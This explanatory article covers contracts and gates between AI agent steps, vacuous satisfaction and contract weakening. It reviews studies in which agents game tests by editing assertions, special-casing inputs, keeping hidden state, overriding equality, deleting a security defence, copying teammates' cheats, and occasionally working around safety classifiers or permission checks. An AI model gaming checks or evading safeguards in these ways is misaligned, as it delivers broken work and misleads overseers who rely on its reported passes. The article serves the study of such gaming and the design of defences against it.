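# Vacuous Satisfaction and Weakening of Contracts by AI Agents

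## What a contract between agent steps is, and how it can be passed without the work

In software engineering, a contract states what a piece of a program may assume when it starts and what it must deliver when it finishes. Developers now also write contracts for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, editing files and running code. They split a long task into steps, give each step a contract, and let the next step begin only when the output meets it. But an output can meet the written conditions even when the agent hasn't done the work. For example, an empty file passes a check that no record is invalid, because it has no records. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meeting a condition because there is nothing for it to constrain. An agent that can edit the conditions can also weaken them until they accept what it has already produced.

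### Steps, contracts and gates

The case for splitting is older than agents. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces it to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1949 that a programmer write down "definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program would follow. Agents add another reason, because in the dominant agent frameworks, according to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a step ends when the agent declares in its output that it has finished. DeepSeek published a harness (the software that runs a model in a loop) in August 2026 whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration". A check between steps replaces this declaration with evidence, and it can stop a mistake before later steps build on it.

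Suppose a company wants to email its customers. Its customer file holds 10,000 records but only 9,400 different email addresses, because some people signed up twice. One agent step removes the duplicates and saves a clean file. The next step sends one email for each record in that file.

The first step's precondition, which it may rely on, is that the customer file exists and holds a list of records, each with a customer number, a name and an email address. Its postcondition, which its output must meet, is that the clean file holds a list of the same kind of records and no two share an email address, ignoring capitalization. The part of these conditions that concerns only the form of the data (a list, three text fields per record) is the typed interface between the steps. Developers usually write it as a schema, which describes the form in a way a program can check. A schema checks only form,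 so a made-up customer with a well-formed email address passes.

The gate is whatever decides whether the output meets the contract. In this example, it is a short script that validates the clean file against the schema and then checks for repeated addresses.

The mailing step can rely only on what the postcondition states about the clean file. In *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction*, Leavens and Naumann describe how to reason about a call to a method, a named operation in a program: check its precondition, treat everything it may change as unknown, then assume its postcondition. They also show that a reasonable-looking postcondition can allow results the caller didn't expect. In their example, an operation adds a number to a set of integers, and its postcondition requires that the set contain the new number and not have shrunk. One implementation can store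 only unbroken ranges, so adding 10 to the set 1, 2, 3 produces every integer from 1 to 10. This meets the contract without any cheating, but a caller who expected four numbers gets ten.

### The Hoare triple and its trivial cases

The usual notation for a contract is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the program C runs, then Q is true when C finishes. In the example, C is whatever the agent's step does. Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, added the rule that makes it useful to split a task into parts: if the result of one part is the precondition of the next, and both parts meet their contracts, the sequence produces the intended result. The rule applies equally to bad contracts, and some triples hold of programs that do nothing useful. The University of Pennsylvania's *Hoare Logic, Part I*, a course text with machine-checked proofs,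 proves three such cases as theorems.

If the precondition is never true, every program meets the contract. Suppose the precondition requires each record to have a region field, and no record has one. The step then cannot violate the contract on any input, so even a program that erases the customer file meets it.

Every program meets a postcondition that is always true, such as "The clean file holds zero or more records". Leaving the postcondition out can have the same effect. In the Java Modeling Language, which Leavens and Naumann use, a method with no stated postcondition gets the default "true", which requires nothing of the implementation.

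A program that loops forever satisfies any contract that does not require it to finish. Hoare acknowledged this by qualifying his notation with "provided that the program successfully terminates". Logicians call that reading partial correctness, while total correctness also requires the program to finish. For agents, the solution is to limit attempts or time and count reaching the limit as failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues use separate final states for runs that passed their gate and runs that used up their budget, so that running out of budget cannot be mistaken for passing.

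### When one contract is at least as strong as another

Contracts change during a project, and it matters which changes take something away from the steps that depend on them. Write (P, Q) for the old contract and (P′, Q′) for the new one. The new contract is at least as strong as the old if

P implies P′, and P and Q′ together imply Q.

The new contract accepts every input that the old one accepted, and on those inputs it guarantees everything the old one guaranteed. Toth (2011), in *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions*, lists this as the "relaxed plug-in" condition for substituting one software component for another. A weakening is any change to a contract that violates this condition.

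The restriction to old inputs lets a new version of the step break the old postcondition on inputs that the old contract excluded. Suppose the new version also accepts records without an email address, and keeps all of them. Its output may now hold fifty records with the same blank address, which the old postcondition forbids, but this happens only on files that the old contract excluded. A company that keeps supplying the old kind of file still gets output that meets the old postcondition.

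One condition is stronger than another if it implies the other. A stronger postcondition makes a contract stronger, but a stronger precondition makes it weaker, so an edit that adds a requirement can weaken the contract. If someone adds "the customer file contains no repeated addresses" to the precondition, the contract looks stricter, but the step has nothing left to do because a plain copy of the file now satisfies it. A change can also make a contract stricter in some cases and looser in others. If a rule compared customer numbers instead of addresses, some clean files that used to pass would fail, and some files that used to fail would pass. That breaks the relation, so the change is a weakening even if the new rule is better.

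Weakening a contract is hard to notice because every test that passed before still passes. By a theorem in *Theory of Programs* (2015), a program that meets a contract still meets it after the precondition is tightened and the postcondition is loosened. In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025), one program refines another by widening the precondition and tightening the postcondition. A change in that direction improves the contract, but it can make a passing program fail.

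### Four routes past the gate

Suppose the agent saves an empty clean file. The schema allows a list of any length, and no two records in an empty list share an address, so the gate passes the file and the mailing step writes to nobody. A stub, which is a function with the right name and signature that does none of the required work, can produce this file with a single line that returns an empty list. Bhardwaj and colleagues shipped a gate with the same flaw. An agent had to repair a ledger, and the gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so the easiest way to pass was to delete every transaction. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but no check enforced it.

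An empty output is the only correct one if the customer file was empty, just as an unchanged copy is correct if the input had no duplicates. Vacuous satisfaction can therefore be detected only by comparing the output with the input, which in this case shows that the output should contain 9,400 customers. A bug can also produce an empty file, for instance when the code filters on a misspelt field name and discards every record. Unlike a stub, the buggy code attempts the work, but the mailing step still receives no customers. A condition that the expected customers be present rejects the output in both cases.

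Special-casing is possible only when the gate's inputs are known in advance. Suppose the company decides to judge the step's code, and the gate runs it on three sample files and compares the results with stored answers. The stub now fails. Code that recognises each sample by its first customer number and returns the stored answer passes, though it may leave the duplicates in any other file. Testing the code on a new file exposes this. It also distinguishes special-casing from a bug, because a bug such as failing to account for capitals affects a describable kind of address whether or not the gate tests it, while special-cased code fails on files outside the samples. Short code is not evidence of special-casing, since three lines that keep the first record for each lower-cased address are a complete method. Even a lookup table is legitimate if it covers every possible input, as a table of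 country codes does.

An agent that can write to the gate's files may change the contract instead of its output. It might edit the script to tolerate 600 repeated addresses, or make the email field optional in the schema. Comparing the old and new contracts by the strength order identifies the weakening without any guess about motive. This matters because the same edit can be a slip, as when a developer tidies the script and drops the lower-casing, or a correction. Two customers in one household may share an address, and a rule that rejects both records is then wrong. The change is illegitimate when the party being judged makes it to get its own output accepted.

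The last route is to supply the value that the gate reads. Suppose the step writes a summary beside the clean file with the line "duplicates remaining: 0", and the gate reads the summary because counting is slow. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check self-attested, because the subject of the check controls the value being tested, however strict the criterion may be. In their own engine, a passing verdict had to carry a non-empty explanation, and the code tested this by calling a text-trimming function on the explanation. An object with its own version of that function returned "looks-fine" and passed with an empty text. Requiring an explanation to be present would not have helped, since the object counted as present. Unintentional bugs can pass just as easily. If the step misses duplicates that differ only in capitalization, it will miss them again when it counts what remains, and report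 zero. The simple and legitimate arrangement is for the step to report its count for the log and for the gate to do its own counting.

### Why retrying until the gate passes favours cheap outputs

Agent steps often run in a loop. The agent produces an output, the gate checks it, and the agent tries again until an output passes or the budget runs out. Bhardwaj and colleagues define their bounded loop this way, and telling an agent to keep going until the tests pass amounts to the same thing. Such a loop returns the first output the gate accepts, which may not be the first correct one.

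A little arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose each attempt independently has probability c of being correct and accepted, and probability w of being defective and accepted; otherwise the gate refuses it. After up to n attempts, the probability that the loop has returned a defective output is

w / (c + w) × (1 − (1 − c − w)ⁿ).

On a hard task, let c be 2% and w be 1%. A single attempt ends in an accepted defect 1% of the time, but this rises to about 15% with twenty attempts and about 32% with a hundred. This requires no intent to deceive, because the agent's attempts vary and the loop keeps one that passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point about published reliability bounds that treat a gate's error rate as fixed per step, even though the error compounds over retries.

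Real attempts depend on earlier ones, which probably makes the problem worse. The agent learns from each refusal which condition failed, and the smallest edit that satisfies that condition is often easier to find than a general method. Deleting the ledger, for example, took one attempt. So the loop tends to end with the easiest output that the gate accepts, which is correct only when correct work is the easiest way to pass. A more capable agent raises c and a better gate lowers w. More retries do neither, although they raise the chance of ending with something correct.

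### What agentic systems enforce

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, applied the Hoare triple to places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. Such a call site is smaller than an agent step but has the same structure. They examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and sorted every condition by how strictly the program enforces it.

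A prompt-only condition is one that the program states to the model but never verifies, such as the ban on deleting ledger rows. A code-checked condition is one that the program tests, rejecting or repairing any value that fails. A capability-bound condition is one that the model has no means to break. For example, a deduplication step with read-only access to the customer file cannot damage that file, whatever the prompt contains.

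The systems enforced 78% of their existing conditions by code or by capability, and 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call. To find missing conditions, the researchers used a standard that did not come from the code. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve, another derived the necessary conditions from that description without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked the results. The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions, including 72% of the expected postconditions. Only 5.3% of call sites satisfied their whole expected contract, and the median site satisfied a third of it.

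In 39% of cases the program checked the property only for some values or on some paths, and in 15% the condition was absent. Programs more often tested whether a reply parsed than whether it was admissible. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. STORM also writes empty sections into its articles, and AgenticSeek, a general-purpose assistant, keeps a summary even if it is empty. Capability limits were the least common protection. Where the expected contract called for one, the programs had it in 25% of cases and used a code check instead in another 40%.

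The expected contracts are a reconstruction, and other analysts might have included somewhat different conditions. The 5.3% is also less surprising than it looks, because each job that a call performs has a median of four conditions and only 37% of conditions were met. If conditions were met independently, only about 2% of jobs would have a complete contract. The 63% and 72% figures are more reliable.

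Weng and colleagues then asked which gaps an attacker or an erring model could turn into harm, and set aside 83% of them. From the rest they identified 60 distinct weaknesses and triggered 38 in practice. Enforcing the missing condition in code stopped the original exploit in all 38, whereas labelling untrusted text in the prompt gave inconsistent results. This is good evidence for using code over prompts. The 83% figure is less reassuring for someone writing contracts between steps, because the screening was for security and excluded any gap whose only effect was a failed run or poorer output. An empty customer file would be in that excluded group.

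## How often agents game contracts, and by which routes

Weng and colleagues counted the gaps in contracts, but not how often agents exploit those gaps. Exploitation is harder to count because a gate records the same pass whether the agent did the work or found a shortcut. To detect it, researchers give agents tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

### Tasks with no honest way to pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* from two existing collections of programming problems. LiveCodeBench consists of puzzles that a single function can solve. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, where a fix may involve several files. Each task has a written description and a set of tests. The researchers had a language model alter one test so that it contradicted the description. An agent that follows the description fails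 the altered test, so they counted every pass as cheating.

Each task has two variants. In the one-off variant, the model changed one expected value. For example, one puzzle is to count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the conflicting variant, the model kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected value, so the same input must give two different results.

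To check the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests against the project's real fix and against the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either version passed. They kept 349 tasks in each variant. They skipped this check for the 103 LiveCodeBench puzzles because they had no reference solutions.

The researchers told agents not to modify the tests and to stop if a test contradicted the documented behaviour. The SWE-bench agents could still open and edit the test files, as developers usually can. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each submission which tests had failed.

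Stronger models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Two newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which passed 70% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%.

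The drop from 76% to 2.9% partly reflects the agents' lack of tools. In the main LiveCodeBench experiment, agents received the tests as text and sent back a function, so they could not edit a test file. When the researchers added tools, most models cheated more on these puzzles too. Harder tasks seem, if anything, to reduce cheating, since agents cheated more on SWE-bench tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut takes some understanding of a large codebase. A low cheating rate on single functions is therefore weak evidence of how often agents will cheat in a step where they can write to a whole repository.

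These rates, including GPT-5's three-quarters, come from tasks where the contract is wrong and honest work always fails, so they don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Two other benchmarks, EvilGenie and SpecBench, also use coding environments in which agents can game the tests.

### Four methods, and who used them

Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four methods, using Claude Opus 4 as the classifier.

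Some agents edited the test. In one scikit-learn task, the test had been altered to require that copying an object replace a class stored in it with a different class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining that Python would not behave that way.

Others special-cased the tested input. GPT-4.1 wrote code that switched to the behaviour a test required whenever it found the attribute name used in that test.

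A third method was to record state between calls, which lets code pass two assertions that contradict each other. In a Django database task, Sonnet 3.7 wrote special-case code that identified the test by its option values, counted the calls, and returned a different database name on the second call.

The fourth method was to override the comparison. A Django test required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that defined itself as equal to any string. This made the test a self-attested check, since the object under test determined the result. The object with its own text-trimming function that got past Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine worked the same way.

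Models from different developers tended to use different methods. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased, while the others still mostly edited tests. Testing a gate with only one developer's model may therefore miss the method that another developer's model would use.

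Vacuous satisfaction does not appear in these figures because the tests in both collections compare results with particular values, so an empty result or a stub usually fails. ImpossibleBench does not estimate how often an agent returns an empty customer file when the contract allows one.

### Retries added less than independent attempts would

On average across all the models, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

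The retry formula in the previous section predicts a much larger increase. On an impossible task, the chance of a correct, accepted output is zero. If each submission independently had a 33% chance of being an accepted cheat, ten submissions would produce one about 98% of the time. The actual figure was 38%, which suggests that agents that do not cheat in their first submission seldom cheat later. This may be partly because the SWE-bench agents could run the tests before submitting, so one submission already contained several attempts. Limiting submissions would have removed only a small part of the cheating in this experiment.

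### Is it cheating to follow the test?

Programmers often treat tests as a more exact statement of what code should do than written descriptions, which are short and go out of date. An agent that finds that a bug report and a test conflict might reasonably follow the test. The instructions for the SWE-bench tasks slightly encouraged this, because one tip was to look at the failing tests to understand the expected behaviour.

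In one Django task, the description asked for a database option's new name to replace its deprecated one, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the old name priority and offered a plausible justification, backward compatibility, which is a common concern in a project with many users. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation.

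The researchers had already told agents which source to follow, and had told them to stop if a test was inconsistent with the documented behaviour rather than shape the code around it. The methods are also hard to explain as good-faith readings, because an agent that believes a test is right has no reason to edit it, and an object that compares equal to every string does not implement any description of the behaviour.

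When Sonnet 3.7 reversed the scikit-learn assertion, it broke the rule against changing tests, but it restored the correct requirement and its explanation was essentially right. The code it delivered may have been sound, yet ImpossibleBench counts this together with code that returns wrong answers. Since edits make up most of the Claude models' cheats, an unknown share of those cheats may be unauthorized corrections. They still matter for a contract, because an agent that corrects a bad test without permission could also wrongly change a good one.

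The validity of the tasks is another weak point. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) examined 349 SWE-bench tasks altered in the ImpossibleBench style and found that 51 of the altered tests checked behaviour that the task description never specified. In one, the bug report was about stacking empty matrices, but the altered test changed a number in a matrix product from 6 to 8. The new number is wrong by ordinary arithmetic, but the report does not mention multiplication. If the same share of GPT-5's one-off tasks had this flaw and GPT-5 passed all of them, its pass rate on the remaining tasks would still be about 72%.

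The conflicting variant avoids most of the argument over interpretation, because normally no reading of a task allows two different results for one input. GPT-5's 54% is therefore better evidence of deliberate gaming than its 76%. In one exception, from the astronomy library Astropy, the original assertion requires an error message to contain one name and the added assertion requires another, so a message containing both names would legitimately satisfy both assertions.

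### Models released in 2026

Biyani and Dvijotham report that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, cheats on 81% of such SWE-bench tasks, but they don't give the instructions, tools or variant behind this figure. Instructions alone can change these rates severalfold, so the five-point difference from GPT-5 is not evidence of a trend, though the behaviour did persist in a newer model. For Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, the paper's percentages measure how well the models detect a broken task, not how often they cheat on one.

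The paper also describes a Django task that required the agent to preserve a defence against session fixation, an attack in which an intruder plants a known session identifier and waits for the victim to log in with it. Given an altered test, the agent deleted the line that resets the identifier, then correctly reported that all tests passed.

Anthropic publishes its own measurements in the system cards that accompany its models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that the model cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the instructions discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively. On impossible tasks that involved using a graphical interface, under neutral instructions, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time and Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0%. These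 tasks are not from ImpossibleBench, so the figures can be used to compare the two Claude models but not to rank them against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with permission checks turned off. This rate is far below the benchmark rates partly because most completions presumably involve no obstacle that would lead an agent to cheat. It also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

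### What merged code shows

If agents routinely removed or loosened tests to get their work accepted, their pull requests, the proposed changes that developers review before adding them to a project, might show it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests with agent involvement and 95,759 without detectable involvement, from 391 Java repositories, making the comparisons within each repository and adjusting for size. Agent-supported pull requests had 1.50 to 1.58 times the odds of adding tests, but only 0.70 to 0.76 times the odds of modifying existing tests and 0.51 to 0.77 times the odds of deleting them. When agent-supported pull requests did modify tests, they more often added assertions.

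This is evidence that agents do not often quietly remove tests in changes that get merged, but it is much weaker evidence about what agents try to do. The sample leaves out changes that reviewers rejected, and an agent may edit a test during its work and restore it before anyone looks. The counts also do not separate a deletion that hides a failure from one that follows the removal of a feature.

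Agents can also fail by leaving tests unchanged. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents relied on failures to guide their work, and an outdated test that passes gives them no failure to work from. In a pipeline, this would leave a contract unchanged after the behaviour it covers had changed.

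*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which entered the data in May and soon supplied most of the pull requests. The share for another agent, Devin, stayed at about a third. The study did not compare agents with people. It also did not assess what the tests covered, so more tests may not have meant more checking.

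A study by Dipongkor and colleagues measured whether the tests in agents' merged pull requests ran any newly added lines that the existing tests had missed. The agents' tests did so in 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5% of the Python ones. In Java the existing tests already ran 61.5% of the new lines, so often little remained to cover. In Python they ran only 27.0%, so existing coverage is a weaker explanation for the low figure. A test that reaches no new lines isn't necessarily empty, since it may, for example, check a result more strictly.

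Counting changed tests does not detect stubs, placeholder return values or suppressed type errors in the production code. The benchmark rates and the pull-request figures therefore do not contradict each other. An agent can add tests more often than people do and still special-case its code when it has no honest way to pass a test.

### When agents see each other's accepted work

Agents in a pipeline often share a repository, a log or a message history, so one agent's shortcut may be visible to the next. Vaid (2026) tested whether this affects the next agent's behavior in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. The tasks were LiveCodeBench puzzles from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the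 task as specified.

In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Code was labeled accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. The rates below come from separate experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in 14 of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Its own task only | 7% |
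| An empty team record, and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had read and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Of these results, people who write contracts might least expect the effect of the sentence about acceptance. Vaid tested it separately on agents working alone, with no teammate's code to copy. With the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. A plain description of how the gate works was enough to make many agents aim to pass the gate, even though the instructions still banned special-casing.

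Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. First, agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat less often when it was labelled "rejected". Second, the record shows them a method. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only code they could see that passed. This would explain why many agents copied cheats even after a rejection. Seeing failures without any cheat to copy also had some effect. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

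The effect of seeing an accepted cheat varied among other models. Seeing one raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

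Warnings helped mainly when they came early. After an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the record labelled as accepted. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. Over three more rounds, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

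In most of these experiments the teammates worked on the same puzzle, so the record contained a ready-made answer. This setup resembles repeated or parallel attempts at one step more than a sequence of different steps. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they went on to a new puzzle in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second puzzle. These results suggest starting each step of a pipeline with a new agent and a short handover instead of the full conversation, although Vaid tested that arrangement with only one model and one kind of task.

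## Writing postconditions that an empty or partial result fails

The tests in ImpossibleBench expect particular values, but contracts between steps often require every item in the output to have some property, such as "every transaction has a category". An empty output always meets such a requirement because it has no items that could violate it.

Unlike a statement about every item, a statement that some item exists is false of an empty collection. An example is the gate in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) for AI-written code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The gate accepts code only if at least one of its postconditions mentions a function or predicate from the specification. A separate clause requires at least one postcondition, so that code with none cannot pass vacuously. This clause is redundant as written, because code with no postconditions already fails the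 first requirement. It would be necessary if the gate instead required every postcondition to mention a function or predicate from the specification.

Arithmetic can also let an empty result pass a postcondition. The sum of an empty list is 0, so two empty columns have equal totals. *AuXSpec* (2026), which uses language models to turn programming problems into formal specifications, bars postconditions from using operations that return an answer where none exists. For natural numbers in Lean, the proof checker it uses, the smallest member of an empty set is 0, and so is 3 minus 5.

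### Vacuous gates

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate vacuous if the condition it checks is true when the files the agent has to produce are missing or empty. (They took the term from model checking, where researchers have studied such empty passes since 2001.) An agent can therefore pass a vacuous gate on its first attempt by deleting its work. The agent is allowed to write to those files, so the deletion breaks no rule against tampering. The log then shows a real verdict from an unaltered gate, and nothing later in the run distinguishes this pass from a success.

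The definition needs adjusting for steps whose correct output is sometimes empty, because P(∅) should be true for some of their inputs. A gate on such a step is vacuous if it accepts an empty output for an input whose correct output is not empty.

The ledger gate described earlier is vacuous because an empty ledger passes it, with totals of 0.0 on both sides and no transaction without a category. The gate shipped in three releases before its authors noticed the flaw. Reading the gate line by line does not reveal it, because debits should equal credits and transactions should have categories, but no line depends on how many transactions there are.

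Another of their vacuous gates was meant to catch invented legal citations, for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. A citation gives a volume, a reporter (a published series of court decisions) and a page. The gate built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a file of known reporters, searched the document for matches, and checked each match against the same file. It passed the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100" because the pattern did not cover F.3d, so the gate found no citations to check.

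Here the gate's own search produced the empty collection from a document that was not empty. An invented citation is also more likely than a real one to name a reporter missing from the file, so the gate was more likely to miss the citations its users most needed it to catch. One repair would be to find citations by their general form (a number, an abbreviation, a number) and then look them up. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) adds that, for any gate that searches for faults, "nothing bad was found" is meaningful only after someone has established that the detector can fire. For this gate, that means trying it on a fake citation to a reporter outside the reference file.

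### Two code shapes of a vacuous test

When the gate is a test suite, the flaw takes two forms. Both of these Python tests pass on an empty clean file:

```python
# The assertion is inside the loop
for record in clean_file:
    assert is_valid(record)

# Collect the failures, then assert that there are none
bad = [r for r in clean_file if not is_valid(r)]
assert not bad
```

The first runs no assertion. The second is harder to spot because its assertion always runs, but an empty file produces an empty list of failures, so the assertion passes.

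Bhardwaj and colleagues scanned the 2,811 test functions of their own engine and found 14 with this flaw. Three of the 14 were meant to check security properties, for example that no tool accepts a file path, and they still passed after the researchers disabled the code that registers tools. Another of the 14 was hours old, and its author had spent that day fixing the same flaw elsewhere. The researchers' first scanner detected the loop form but missed the other form.

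The problem predates agents. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, searched 67 popular Java projects for passing tests with an assertion that never ran, and found 427 in 26 projects. One test, from Alibaba's Sentinel, has its assertion inside a loop over a list that is always empty. In most of the 427, the assertion is instead in a branch that the test did not take. Their method cannot detect the second form above, because the assertion in that form does run.

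*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild programs from scratch, uses a static check of its test code to flag tests whose only assertions are in a loop with no earlier length check, and tests that use Python's `any()` or `all()` without first checking that the collection is non-empty. It also flags tests that check only a length, because a collection can have the right length and still have the wrong contents.

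### Counting the outputs a contract accepts

Working through a small input shows how many different outputs a postcondition allows. Suppose the customer file holds five records under three email addresses. Ann and Ben have two records each, and Cho has one. The postcondition requires that every record in the clean file come from the input and that no two share an address.

The clean file can hold either of Ann's records or neither, which makes three possibilities. There are also three for Ben and two for Cho. If order is ignored, the postcondition accepts 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 clean files, including the empty one.

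| Condition added | Clean files accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| At least one record | 17 |
| At least two records | 12 |
| Every input address appears | 4 |
| Every input address appears, with its latest record | 1 |

The gap grows quickly with the size of the file. If 600 of the company's 9,400 addresses appear twice and the rest once, the original postcondition accepts 3⁶⁰⁰ × 2⁸⁸⁰⁰ clean files, a number with 2,936 digits. Only 2⁶⁰⁰ of them include every address.

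*AuXSpec* requires each postcondition to state what kind of object could be the answer and what distinguishes the correct answer from others of that kind. The original postcondition states only the first. How strict the second should be depends on the next step. If the mailing uses only the address, all four files that include every address are equally good, and requiring the latest record would reject honest work for no benefit. If the email greets customers by name, an outdated record could matter.

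### Existence obligations

An existence obligation requires that the right items, or the right number of them, are present before the gate checks their properties. Its weakest form is "at least one record", which in the example excludes only the empty file. A non-empty result can easily be mistaken for a complete one. In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of code with machine-checked specifications, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a postcondition for adding two numbers stored as lists of digits. The postcondition checked that the result was non-empty and its digits valid, but omitted the ban on leading zeros.

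An exact count is stronger. In the example, requiring three records leaves the same four files as requiring every address, because three records with different addresses must cover all three customers. But the gate has to work out the count from the input. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines its own benchmark, in which agents download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result with a report. The scorer judged correctness by comparing the number of submitted records with the number in the agent's report, rather than with a count worked out from the input. An empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1.

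A postcondition that pins the identities of the required items is stronger still. The repaired ledger gate stores the identifiers of the original transactions and fails if any has disappeared. This catches an agent that deletes only the troublesome transactions, which a non-empty check would miss. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that removing the offending item instead of repairing it also got an edit past the gate in three unrelated tasks, which involved measurable objectives, software dependencies and commit messages. They had shown coding agents the purpose of each task but not its gate, and asked for edits that met the stated requirement while defeating its intent. Because the researchers asked for evasions, the results show that these gates could be passed this way, but not how often agents would do so unprompted.

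### Tying the output to the input

Checking the number of records does not exclude invented ones. Zhang and colleagues' scorer gave invented records 0.987, the same score it gave the correct ones. Attaching a contradictory report to the correct records lowered the score by 0.398. Their repaired scorer compares the submission with the true set of records and penalizes both omissions and wrong entries, so the invented records score 0 and the correct ones score 1.

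Generated contracts can have the same gap. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates specifications written by language models, describes a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but not to belong to the collection, so any invented list of that length passes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) shows a specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers. The specification fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length would meet it.

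In the customer example, "every record comes from the input" should cover the whole record, not just the address. Otherwise the step could pair Ann's address with a different name.

### Conserved totals

Some quantities should be the same before and after a step. If the deduplication step also saves the records it removes, the two output files should together hold the 10,000 records from the input. The gate can check this by counting records, and the check will fail if a bug drops part of the input.

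Checking only the total is a weak postcondition. An agent could move every record into the removed file and leave the clean file empty, and the total would still be 10,000. Errors can also cancel out, as when a step loses one record and adds a made-up one.

A stricter version requires each input record to be in exactly one of the two files, and each removed record to refer to a kept record with the same address. Every address in the input must then appear in the clean file, so that file can no longer be empty. The gate can check this with one lookup per record, and a person investigating a complaint can see why a particular record was removed.

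### Two-way conditions

A two-way condition states that an item is in the output if and only if it qualifies. For the customer file:

A record is in the clean file if and only if it is in the input and no later input record has the same address.

The "only if" half rejects invented and outdated records, and the "if" half rejects omissions. The gate still needs the rule against repeated addresses, because a file that lists Ann's latest record twice can satisfy both halves.

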